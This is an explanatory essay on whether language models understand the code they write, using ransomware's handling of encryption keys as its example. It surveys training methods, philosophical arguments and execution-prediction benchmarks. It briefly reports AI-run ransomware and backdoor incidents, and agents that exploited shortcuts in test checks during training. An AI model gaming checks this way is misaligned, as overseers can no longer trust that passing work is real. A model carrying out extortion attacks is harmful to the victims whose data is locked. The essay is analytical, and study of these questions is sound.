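# Whether language models can write working ransomware and other malicious code without understanding it

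## How a language model writes code, and what understanding it could mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing that include a great deal of source code, so the models can write software as well as prose. Most of that software is ordinary, but some of it is malware, which damages, spies on or locks up computers against their owners' will. Ransomware is malware that locks up data and demands money for its release, and language models have begun to play a part in it. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, described an attack that encrypted 1,342 records without keeping the key. His team at the security company Sysdig assessed that a language model ran the attack from end to end.

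Working code is code that runs and does what was requested. If someone asks a model for a program that encrypts files, anyone can check whether it works by running it. It is much harder to check whether the model understood anything in writing it. One answer is that the model only did pattern completion, producing likely text from regularities in its training data without representing what the text means or does. Another is that a writer is unlikely to get a program of any length right without some idea of what it does. People who give these answers often mean different things by "understanding", so it helps to look first at where the code comes from and what a ransomware program would have to do correctly.

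### From the next token to working code

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software has turned into numbers. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In training the text already exists, so every position comes with its right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this sum, over all positions t, as small as possible:

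−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to xₜ, the token that actually came next, based on the tokens before it. The penalty is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The formula doesn't involve running a program. If a model learns anything about what code does, it's because that knowledge helps predict the next token.

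*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the training text of a coding model that anyone can download. The Qwen Team took an existing model and trained it further on trillions of tokens, including code in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion of the tokens came from whole repositories (all the files of a project together), so that the model could learn how one file depends on another. Much of the material includes more than code. For example, the team took pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and turned each into a description of a problem in ordinary language, the surrounding code, and the edit that solved it. The training text therefore links programs to statements of what people wanted from them, which gives even a model that learns only from text some material for learning what programs are for.

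A model fresh from this kind of training continues text, and does not reliably answer requests. Developers deal with that by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a chosen set of examples, here requests with good answers. The Qwen Team had a second model play the part of the user, try to run the code in each proposed answer, and look at the error messages and at what had changed on the machine. Answers that did not work dropped out of the training set. (Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline certain requests, and this is refusal training.)

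Reinforcement learning goes a step further and makes training material of the model's own attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lays out the usual loop. The trainers draw a programming task that comes with tests, the model writes a solution, and an isolated computer runs the tests and works out a reward:

r = tests passed / total tests

An update then makes high-scoring attempts more likely, and the loop repeats with a new task, thousands of times. A solution that passes six out of ten tests earns 0.6, so the model can still learn from partly correct attempts. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used a stricter rule on 1,700 tasks. The reward was the share of target checks that the new code passed, but it fell to zero if the code failed a test of something that had worked before.

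This differs from next-token prediction because the reward depends on what a program does when it runs, regardless of how closely it resembles existing code. But the reward reflects only the behaviour that the tests check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* holds that a model cannot fool a test suite, provided the tests are well written, which is a large assumption. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that careless construction can produce test environments that never run the intended tests. The Qwen Team used software agents to build its environments, found that the agents exploited superficial shortcuts in the checking, and had to filter out checks that did not work. Similarly, if a test for an encryption program checks only whether the files have become unreadable, a program that throws the key away gets full marks.

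Most serious coding by models now happens inside another loop that runs while the model is in use. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model outputs either a final message or a request to run a command. If it requests a command, the surrounding program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model makes no more requests. A single turn can include hundreds of these requests. The model still only produces tokens, but its prompt now contains information about what happened on a real machine.

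So working code from an agent is weaker evidence about what the model had right at the outset than working code from a single attempt, because an error message may have supplied what the model had missed. But getting from an error message to the correct repair also takes some competence. Mehta and colleagues found that agents dropped a requirement or tested only the cases their code already handled. The loop does little to catch these failures. An agent that has missed a requirement, for example, will probably not write a test for it.

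### What ransomware has to do

The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines ransomware as malware that encrypts files, making them and the systems that rely on them unusable, after which the attackers demand a ransom for decryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The scheme therefore has to encrypt the victim's data, leave the attacker in sole control of the key, and be able to restore the data once the victim has paid. The encryption is ordinary software, but the design can go wrong in how it controls the key.

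An early attempt, the AIDS Trojan, went wrong there. As Young and Yung (2017) recall in *Cryptovirology*, it scrambled the names of its victims' files and asked for money, but it used the same key for scrambling and unscrambling, and anyone who took the program apart could find that key in its code. Young and Yung published a solution in 1996, in a paper meant as a warning. It was to use public-key cryptography, in which keys come in pairs, a public one that locks and a private one that unlocks, and the public key does not reveal the private one. The malware carries only the public key, so an analyst can read every line of the program and still be unable to undo what it did. Modern ransomware uses the same idea. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* reports that the attackers behind the Interlock ransomware hold the only private key that can release the keys to the individual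 files.

If nobody holds the key, a program that encrypts files only destroys data. MITRE's *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers both encryption for ransom and encryption that makes data permanently inaccessible because the key is "not saved or transmitted". The two can look alike to a victim. NotPetya, which spread in June 2017, encrypted files, displayed a payment address and gave each victim an identification code. US government analysts found no evidence that this code was related to the encryption key, so the attackers might have been unable to restore files even for victims who paid. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) concluded that NotPetya behaved more like destructive malware than like ransomware.

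Human programmers wrote NotPetya, and the US government attributes it to the Russian military, so the missing link may have been deliberate. When a program written by a language model loses its key, the model might not have understood what the key is for, it might have made a slip, or the person instructing it might have wanted to destroy data. The program alone may not be enough to tell which. A lost key doesn't always prevent extortion, since many attackers also steal the data and threaten to publish it, according to the *#StopRansomware Guide*.

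### Four things that "understanding" could mean

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues (2021) distinguished what understanding is from how anyone could tell that a model has it. They thought it was too early to rule out that future models would understand language, but saw no guarantee of it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) proposes semantic competence as a notion that is easier to work with than understanding. One part of this competence concerns inference between words, and another concerns connecting words to things.

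Code allows a finer division than that. Execution semantics is what a program does step by step on a given input, such as which branch it takes or what value a variable holds after the third pass through a loop. Function is what the whole program achieves, such as making files unreadable without a key. Purpose is what someone wants the program for, such as extorting payment. Harm recognition is when a model detects that a request or a program would wrong someone.

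A model could follow an encryption program line by line, correctly predicting that it opens each file, replaces the contents with other bytes and moves on. It could do this without having anything that amounts to "these files are now unreadable without the key", which is a fact about the program as a whole. Conversely, helpful variable names might be enough for a model to label a program as file encryption even if it could not work out what happens to an empty file, or that a later line overwrites the key.

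Encryption code can serve different purposes. Companies encrypt their own laptops so that a thief cannot read them, and MITRE lists a ransomware program that does all its locking with BitLocker, a legitimate encryption tool. A model could represent exactly what such a tool does and have no representation of extortion. The way its code handles the key would be a sign of this. A program that discards the key still fully carries out the instruction "Encrypt these files", and the reason to keep the key, and to keep it from the victim, is to exchange it for a ransom.

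A model can also grasp the purpose of malicious code but have a poor grasp of how the code works. In an attack from early 2026, IBM's researchers found a working backdoor (a hidden way into a computer) that a language model had probably written. Its variable names suggested a malicious purpose. Its comments described it as "polymorphic", a word for malware that alters its own code, but the program couldn't do that.

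A model could also understand how the extortion works without recognizing that it is wrong. A demand, a price, a deadline and a key on payment resemble a sale, and a model could work out every step without registering that the victim never agreed to any of it. The code doesn't show whether anyone consented. When a company hires testers to stage a mock ransomware attack on its own spare machines, their program may be much the same as a criminal's, but nobody is wronged. In the opposite case, a model treats the word "ransomware" as a bad sign without knowing how such a program works, as many people do.

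None of this requires a view on whether models have experiences. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, imagine a chatbot, Z, that does as well as people on every possible test and, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. They argue that people who disagree about whether Z understands are using different definitions. A model has what they call functional understanding of a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert. Conscious understanding also requires that there is something it is like to be the model. Even if we reserve the word "understand" for conscious beings, it is still an open question whether a given model represents the fact that losing the key makes the files unrecoverable, and whether that fact affects the code it writes.

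*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) points out that many theories of consciousness require a model of the world, so evidence that a language model contains one would bear on whether it is conscious as well as whether it understands. But researchers can look for a world model before addressing consciousness, and finding one would not show that the language model feels anything.

### What would count as evidence

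Functional understanding is tested only by behaviour, and an old objection to such tests is that a machine could pass by looking up stored answers. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that a finite machine cannot store answers to endlessly many questions, and that a misleading cue must fail somewhere, or it would not be misleading. This reply works for Z, which passes every possible test. Actual tests are finite, and a model trained on trillions of tokens may have seen something close to any of them, so the test cases have to be new. Mehta and colleagues found that their trained model also improved on three sets of tasks released after they had collected their training data. This is good evidence that skill at building software carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but weaker evidence about which of the four senses of understanding lies behind that skill.

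The natural way to test a model's grasp of execution semantics is to ask it to predict what a program will do. Researchers give the model a program and an input that it cannot have seen together, ask for the result, and compare the answer with what the machine produces. A perturbation test then changes the program or the input slightly and checks whether the answers stay correct. Testing whether the model represents a program's function, or what the program achieves, requires a different sort of change. Such a model should group together two programs that achieve the same thing with almost no lines in common, and should notice when one altered line stops a program from achieving its purpose, even if the program looks much the same.

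The best way to test whether a model uses a program's purpose is to change the circumstances so that the right code changes too. For example, a company might want to encrypt its backups, and also to encrypt old disks before throwing them out. Both programs make data unreadable without a key, but the backups are worthless unless somebody keeps the key safe, while the disks are safest if nobody has it. A model that uses the purpose would treat the key differently in the two programs without being told to. Harm recognition can be tested in a similar way, by keeping the program the same, varying whether the machine's owner consents, and checking whether the model responds to the wrong done to the owner or only to the wording of the request. A refusal alone is poor evidence that a model recognizes harm, since training can make it refuse in response to particular words.

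A model's behaviour can suggest understanding it lacks or hide understanding it has, so researchers also examine its internal computations. At each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from those numbers, such as the current value of a variable. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains this information, but not that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to alter the hidden state to change the property and see whether the output changes accordingly.

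Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think that findings like these, combined with a theory of understanding, make it increasingly hard to defend the view that models merely imitate. They prefer to distinguish tiers of understanding rather than give a yes or no answer. They also note that models, unlike people, use quite different mechanisms in parallel. If that is right, a model could do something like a proper calculation for one program and rely on a familiar variable name for the next, so a good result on one kind of code would not necessarily extend to another.

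## Could pattern completion alone produce working code?

If a model can calculate properly for one program but rely on a familiar variable name for the next, perhaps it could rely on familiar patterns every time and still write programs that run. Philosophers argued long before today's language models that good output does not establish understanding. But they had conversation in mind, and unlike conversation, code has to run on a machine, so some of their premises apply to code better than others.

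### Following rules without knowing what the symbols mean

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand out when others come in, identifying them only by shape. People outside pass in a story and some questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He aimed the argument at a Yale program that answered questions about restaurant stories, such as whether a man who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it.

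The argument depends on three premises: a computer only manipulates symbols by their shapes, the man does everything the computer does, and the man understands no Chinese. Together they imply that manipulating symbols by rule isn't enough for understanding.

Suppose the symbols coming in are a request for a program that encrypts files, and the symbols going out are the program. The man follows his rules and the program runs, but he has no idea that files exist. That seems as conceivable as the original story. But execution semantics also consists of rules for changing symbols. If the man had rules for what each instruction does to the stored values, he could work through the program by hand and write down every variable at every step. He would then know what the program does step by step, which is all that execution semantics covers. He still wouldn't know that the values are somebody's photographs,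 or why anyone would pay to get them back. The room is therefore a better argument that someone can write a program without understanding its purpose than that they can write it without understanding its execution.

Defenders of the systems reply, the best-known objection, grant that the man understands no Chinese but argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can respond that the man now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese, and that the Chinese one understands things he would deny understanding if asked in English. Searle replies that the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether it knows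 more than that is what they disagree about, so his reply won't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with him.

A more practical difficulty is that Searle's conclusion covers every possible program, however it works inside. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees (he understands English well, French less well and German less still), but he says the computer has none. He would therefore say the same of a model that reliably keeps the encryption key and one that repeatedly loses it. Even if his argument is right, it doesn't explain why those two models differ.

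### How much of it could be memory

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts that way and prints the next line. It does the same for each later remark, matching the whole conversation so far, until the hour is up. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If such a machine is possible, and it behaves as an intelligent speaker would without being intelligent, then whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

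The equivalent for code would be a table that pairs every request with a working program. Take programs of only 200 tokens, a couple of dozen lines or so, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings is

50,000²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴⁰

There are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible strings of 200 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, but excluding the nonsense still leaves far too many for a training set to cover. Block made a similar estimate for an hour of talk. He supposed that 10¹⁵ of some 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences make sense, so a hundred sensible sentences in a row can form 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. If excluding nonsense also halved the exponent for code, 10⁴⁷⁰ programs would remain, while a training set of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ stretches of 200 tokens.

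Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so a logically possible counterexample was enough, even though his machine could never be built. His example can't support the claim that an actual language model is a lookup table, because that would require a table that could physically exist.

A model doesn't have to store whole programs, so this rules out less than it seems to. Suppose a model stored 10,000 fragments of 20 tokens each, about as much text as a long novel. Ten fragments in a row make a 200-token program, and there are 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, ways to choose them. The huge number of possible programs therefore shows that a model must combine pieces, but not that what the pieces do affects how it combines them. Block himself considered a machine of this sort that needs less storage, with a modest stock of conversations and a "bag of tricks" like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program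 that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. He thought that tricks only postpone the point at which the numbers become unmanageable, but postponing it might be enough for a short program in a familiar style.

One of his other examples fits this case better than the table does. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His play is evidence of their intelligence but not of his own. A model that reuses fragments of code by human programmers is in a similar position, except that it has to make the fragments fit together, while Jones only has to pass on moves.

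Fitting code fragments together is often easy. Zhao (2026) points out in *Why Code, Why Now* that a sorting function gives the same result in a web server as in any other program, provided that it has no side effects and shares no stored data with the rest of the program. An encryption key breaks that condition because one part of the program creates it, another uses it, and the program has to save it before ending. Shallow recombination of fragments should therefore work least well for code that handles the key.

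There is good evidence that shallow methods can pass for competence on tasks other than coding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives the example of BERT, an early language model that came close to human performance on a test of which statement fits an argument. Researchers noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT fell to roughly the level of guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that much larger models can exploit correlations too subtle for people to find.

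Zhao thinks code leaves less room for this, because a compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, rejects bad syntax and mismatched types however natural they look. The point is fair for syntax and types, but a program with perfect syntax can still discard its encryption key.

### Learning from text alone

The next argument is about where a model could have got any understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of the islanders. It gets through the small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off an attacking bear with some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice because it has never connected the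 words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

The argument's premises are that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, that the training text contains only words, and that nobody can work out a relation from only one side of it. Bender and Koller also applied the argument to a model that trains on a vast amount of Java source code, without any of the programs' inputs or outputs, and then has to execute a program. They argued that the source code alone doesn't contain the information the model would need.

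Training text can contain both code and evidence of what it does, so the premise that it contains only one side of the relation is weak for code. Programmers write down examples of what a function returns, write tests that state the expected result, and paste error messages next to the code that caused them. A program's output is usually text, so it can be included in training data, unlike a physical object such as a bear. The Qwen Team's training data linked changes in code to descriptions of the problems they solved, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for what its programs do when they run. The Decoder reported an MIT experiment by Jin and Rinard in which a model trained only to predict tokens contained information about program states.

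The octopus thought experiment is stronger as an argument about purpose. A test suite contains no victims, so a model can learn about extortion only from what people have written about it. But people have written a great deal about it, including what those involved want and why. The octopus had presumably never seen a message about fighting off a bear. If it had read ten thousand, it might have given decent advice, and it's not obvious what its understanding of the situation would then lack, apart from the experience of being in it.

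*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now common term "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that when a model produces well-formed English, its readers "take it in and apply meaning to it".

The parrot argument explains why a vague paragraph can seem wise, but it doesn't explain well why a program runs, because a missing variable stops a program and a reader can overlook a gap in prose. Part of the argument still holds. The rules of the programming language determine what a program does, whoever or whatever wrote it, so the code can have a definite meaning even if the model meant nothing by it. A real parrot could also recite working code by chance, but chance doesn't explain why a model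 produces it so often.

### Letting the compiler do the checking

Perhaps a model doesn't need to write correct code reliably, because a compiler or test suite can check each program it proposes, and users receive only the ones that pass. The correctness would then come from the checker. Zhao provides most of the material for this argument, although the paper's thesis is about why models learn code so readily.

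A type checker can quickly confirm that a program's parts fit together, but finding a program that passes may mean searching a space that grows exponentially with the program's length. Two mathematical results concern learning from valid examples alone. Gold showed that for most classes of languages, such a learner cannot work out which language the examples come from. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that it can often still learn to produce new valid strings indefinitely, because it only has to stay inside some safe part of the language.

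Zhao concludes that code models do not understand their programming languages "in any complete sense". They can't reliably decide whether an arbitrary program is valid, even though they keep writing valid ones. This conclusion still allows for partial understanding. Many human programmers also use only the part of a language they know, and we don't usually say they fail to understand that part.

A little arithmetic shows how much a checker can do. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is

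1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of writing a working program on each attempt has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. Someone who saw only the program that worked would badly overestimate the model's ability.

But the checker can only select among the candidates it gets, so something else must make good candidates likely. Choosing one program out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, or ten yes-or-no choices. Picking out one particular string of 200 tokens takes about 3,100 bits. Even if 10⁵⁰⁰ different strings would do the job equally well, landing on any of them would take about 1,460 bits. The checker can supply about ten of those, and the rest must come from elsewhere, in practice the model and its prompt.

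I think this reply succeeds, but it's easy to overstate. An error message carries more information than a bare pass or fail. Tests were also used during training to filter examples and reward attempts, so part of what the model contributes comes from that earlier checking. The reply doesn't establish what form the contribution takes. It could be a large stock of code fragments with good statistics about how they combine, or a representation of what programs do.

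The checking argument also can't explain success at anything the tests leave out. If a model's first attempt stores the key, and no test tries to restore the files, the checker can't explain why the code stores it. Familiar fragments still might, because legitimate encryption code normally stores its key.

### Competence, comprehension and what lies between

Selection over a long period can produce things that work without anyone understanding them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". His examples included natural selection, which produced wings without understanding aerodynamics, and Turing's computing machines, which do arithmetic without understanding what arithmetic is. On his account, there can be a good reason for a trait that no creature has ever thought of. Similarly, training might give a model the habit of saving the key before a program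 ends. The model would have the habit because of what happened to programs that didn't save the key, but it wouldn't have to represent that reason.

Dennett thought that comprehension is built out of competences and comes in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that machines lack. Suppose a model can predict what an encryption program will do, detect that one changed line loses the key, and explain to a victim why paying won't help. On Dennett's view, each of these abilities leaves less comprehension for the model to lack.

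Mitchell and Krakauer mention his phrase and ask whether the behaviour of language models might instead be "a new, nonhuman form of understanding". They are distinguishing kinds of understanding more than amounts. Human understanding, they say, relies on concepts, which are compact models of what causes what. Concepts need little data and let people reason about cases they have never met. Language models rely on enormous numbers of correlations, and Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it would still make sense to call these spurious if they could do everything that concepts do.

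In a 2022 survey, 480 language-processing researchers were about evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, with 51% agreeing that it could. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that Mitchell and Krakauer do not define understanding or propose a way to evaluate it. Their view therefore allows for a model that understands encryption in its own way, but gives no means of recognizing one.

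Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they look for three sorts of connection inside models. In their account, a model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature responds to many different descriptions of the same thing. They cite a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages and to code that draws eyes. A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into particular facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when a compact mechanism replaces many memorized facts. For a model writing an encryption program, the three might be a single feature for the key whatever the variable is called, a record that the key exists only in memory so far, and a general rule that losing the key means losing the files.

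One answer to the comparison with Block's machine draws on grokking, in which a model in training seems for a long time only to memorize its examples, then quite suddenly becomes good at new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time. A lookup table such as Block's machine would not be expected to change in this way. But researchers first saw grokking in small models that were learning arithmetic, so it shows that this kind of training can produce more than memorization, without showing that it did so in any particular coding model.

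A feature that activates for keys might not affect what the model writes, and the same is true of anything a probe finds. Beckmann and Queloz therefore give weight to experiments that change a feature. When researchers at Anthropic increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Such an experiment shows that a feature affects what the model writes, but not that the model relies on anything so sophisticated when it writes an ordinary program.

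### Right definitions, wrong uses

People usually test whether someone understands something by asking questions about it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this works on people for a reason that may not apply to language models: people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and their mistakes are consistent with each other. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus, so a few good questions are enough to expose the misunderstanding.

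They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone S is a minimal set of questions that no human could get entirely right without having the correct interpretation. A model has Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages, when

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

It answers the questions that would settle the matter for a person, and still has the concept wrong.

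The experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, Mancoridis and colleagues asked it to use the concept. It failed about 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. The models were wrong about 27% of the time when sorting examples from non-examples, a score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

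These figures are a poor guide to how often a current coding model does this. The models are several generations old, none of the concepts came from programming, and Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of the failures, rather than a human score, to answer the worry that people might fail the same tasks. But whatever the rates, a correct explanation of why ransomware must keep its key is weak evidence that the model's own program will keep it.

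Programmers write test suites to catch the kinds of mistakes programmers make, so a model that makes stranger mistakes could write faulty code that passes every test. A model could also write a correct program and explain it incorrectly.

### Where the views make different predictions

Searle's conclusion would hold no matter what programs a model wrote, and Block's is about what happens inside a machine whose behaviour is already perfect. Neither implies anything we could look for in the code, but the other views do.

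If models only recombine fragments of code they have seen, their accuracy should depend on how familiar the code looks. Changing the variable names, or swapping a common construction for a rare equivalent, should make them less accurate. They should also do badly on tests where they predict the output of unusual programs. Their mistakes should cluster where distant parts of a program have to share something.

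If models produce working code mainly because a compiler and tests catch their mistakes, their final attempts should be much better than their first, and they should usually fail without those checks. Behavior that no test covers should be correct only about as often as familiar code happens to handle it correctly.

Bender and Koller's argument implies that a model should learn what code does when it runs far better from code paired with its outputs than from any amount of additional source code. It also implies that the model should learn less about a program's purpose, because running a program doesn't show what somebody wanted it for.

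Beckmann and Queloz would expect a single model to write some kinds of code correctly whatever names are used, and to fail at other kinds when the names change. Where the model is robust to these changes, researchers should be able to find the internal state responsible and change the program by changing that state. If the model is only completing patterns, they should find no such state.

The views also predict different code for a company that encrypts both its backups and the old disks it is throwing out. A model that uses the purpose of the encryption would keep only the key to the backups, while one that recombines fragments should treat both keys the way most encryption code does, unless its training data also included disk-wiping programs.

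## Tests of whether models know what code does when it runs

Researchers have asked models to predict what programs will do, to test whether the models only recombine fragments of code. The programs are harmless exercises with numbers, lists and text, but a program that encrypts files takes the same kinds of steps.

### A function traced by hand

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. The researchers had a language model write the functions, ran them to get the true outputs, and filtered them, aiming for problems that a good programmer could do mentally in about a minute. In the main task, output prediction, the model is given the function and the input and has to predict the output. In the reverse task, it is given the function and the output and has to find any input that produces that output.

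One of the functions takes a list of numbers and makes it longer. Given a list of five, it finds the number fourth from the end and adds a copy of it to the end of the list. It then does the same for the number third from the end, the number second from the end, and the last number. Starting from 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, the steps are:

| Pass | Place, counting from the end | Number there | List afterwards |
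|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fourth | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6 |
| 2 | third | 3 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3 |
| 3 | second | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6 |
| 4 | last | 6 | 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6 |

The list grows while the function is reading it, so each pass counts back from a new end. GPT-4 answered 2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1. That would be correct if the function copied from the original five numbers, which is more usual in code. GPT-4 seems to have followed the loop but missed how each pass affects the next.

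In 2024, GPT-4 correctly predicted 63% of the outputs in CRUXEval when it answered immediately and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The best open model (one that anyone can download) scored 44%. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) reports scores of about 99% for two newer models. But CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, so its answers may have been in the newer models' training data.

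### New inputs for the same programs

Spiess and colleagues kept the programs but changed the inputs, using an automatic procedure that altered each input in ways that suited its type. They then ran the programs again to get the new answers. They tested 14 models on 684 programs, with ten new inputs for each program. They also introduced a stricter score, which counts a program only if the model gives the right answer for every input. The table shows results for half of the models, in per cent.

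| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Programs with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10 | 99.36 | 97.16 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78 | 96.61 | 82.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12 | 79.61 | 56.14 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.25 | 65.06 | 33.48 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 64.91 | 62.91 | 29.68 |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.20 | 43.26 | 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.94 | 41.81 | 16.81 |

The other seven are small open models that scored between 12% and 65% on the original inputs. GPT-5.2 was the only model of the 14 whose score changed by more than three percentage points between the original and new inputs. So the other 13 were not simply repeating published answers, or they would have done much worse on the new inputs. Gemini 3 Pro's result is especially hard to explain by recall, because the model got almost everything right on newly machine-generated inputs.

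Models with similar average scores can differ widely on the stricter score. Nemotron 7B and Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B got similar shares of the altered inputs right, but the Qwen model got almost four times as many programs completely right.

### Mistakes that cluster by program

Suppose GPT-5.2 had the same 79.61% chance of being right on every altered input, whatever the program and whatever its other answers. Its chance of getting all ten right for a given program would be

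0.7961¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

If the model's mistakes had been independent, it would have got about 10% of the programs completely right, but it got 56%. (Spiess and colleagues don't make this comparison, which is calculated from their figures.) Its mistakes therefore clustered by program. It gave roughly 1,395 wrong answers, all on 300 of the 684 programs, where it got between 40% and 50% of answers wrong. Nemotron 14B's mistakes clustered too. It got 33% of programs completely right, compared with the roughly 1% expected if its mistakes had been independent.

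This rules out the possibility that GPT-5.2 executes every program in the same way and makes random mistakes. Whatever it does works reliably on some programs and poorly on others, as Beckmann and Queloz would expect.

It's only modest support for them, though. Programs differ in difficulty, and a person who worked through all 684 would also make most of their mistakes on the hard ones. Ten variations on one input also tend to resemble each other, so a shortcut that works for one may work for all. For example, if a function deletes the spaces from a piece of text and none of the ten inputs contains a space, a model that returns the text unchanged gets all ten right. And a model that gets half the inputs wrong may know what every line does except one.

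Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions in each run, meaning every time the program checks whether to repeat a loop or which branch to take. Across all the models, accuracy was 58.54% for runs with at most one decision and 33.65% for runs with more than 27. A model that really works through the steps but sometimes makes mistakes would show this pattern. However, the overall link between the number of decisions and accuracy was weak, and Gemini 3 Pro tended to be more accurate on runs with more decisions.

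Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found another kind of clustering in programs that models wrote for programming contests, reported in *Coding Triangle*. The models' wrong solutions mostly failed the same test cases, while people's wrong solutions failed in more varied ways. The researchers attribute this to biases in the training data. Whatever the cause, repeated attempts by models are not independent, so the earlier arithmetic about proposing many programs and checking them overestimated the models' chances of success.

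### New names, rewritten code and programs that crash

A more direct test of the recombination view changes how a program looks but not what it does. Spiess and colleagues replaced all the names in each program with common ones from 50 large Python projects, so the new names were familiar but unrelated to the program. All 14 models did worse, by 4.3 points on average. GPT-5.2's score fell from 99.24% to 75.75%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell only to 98.37%. In a separate test, they rewrote the code without changing its results, for example by turning one kind of loop into another or inserting lines that never run. GPT-5.2's score fell to 76.40%, GPT-5 Nano's from 97.20% to 87.92%, and Gemini 3 Pro's to 95.79%.

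Names shouldn't affect the score of a system that only executes code, so the models were getting some help from them. For most models, the help was small. If the open models had relied mainly on familiar names, replacing those names should have lowered their scores by far more than a few points.

Some altered inputs made the programs crash, for instance by requesting the fifth item of a three-item list. The standard prompt never mentions errors and tells the model to fill in a value. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 14.77% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 48.56% and GPT-5 Nano 71.95%. When Spiess and colleagues added a sentence about errors and an example of one, the scores rose to 80.58%, 98.20% and 88.49%. So most of the failure came from how the models interpreted the question rather than from a poor grasp of how code runs. A programmer who uses a model to check code might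 also fail to mention errors, and would then get a confident prediction of an output that the program never produces.

### Why GPT-5.2 fell so far

GPT-5.2's drop is odd because GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model from the same company, did not share it. Spiess and colleagues guess, but did not test, that Nano is a compressed version of a larger model and that the compression made it less prone to overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely).

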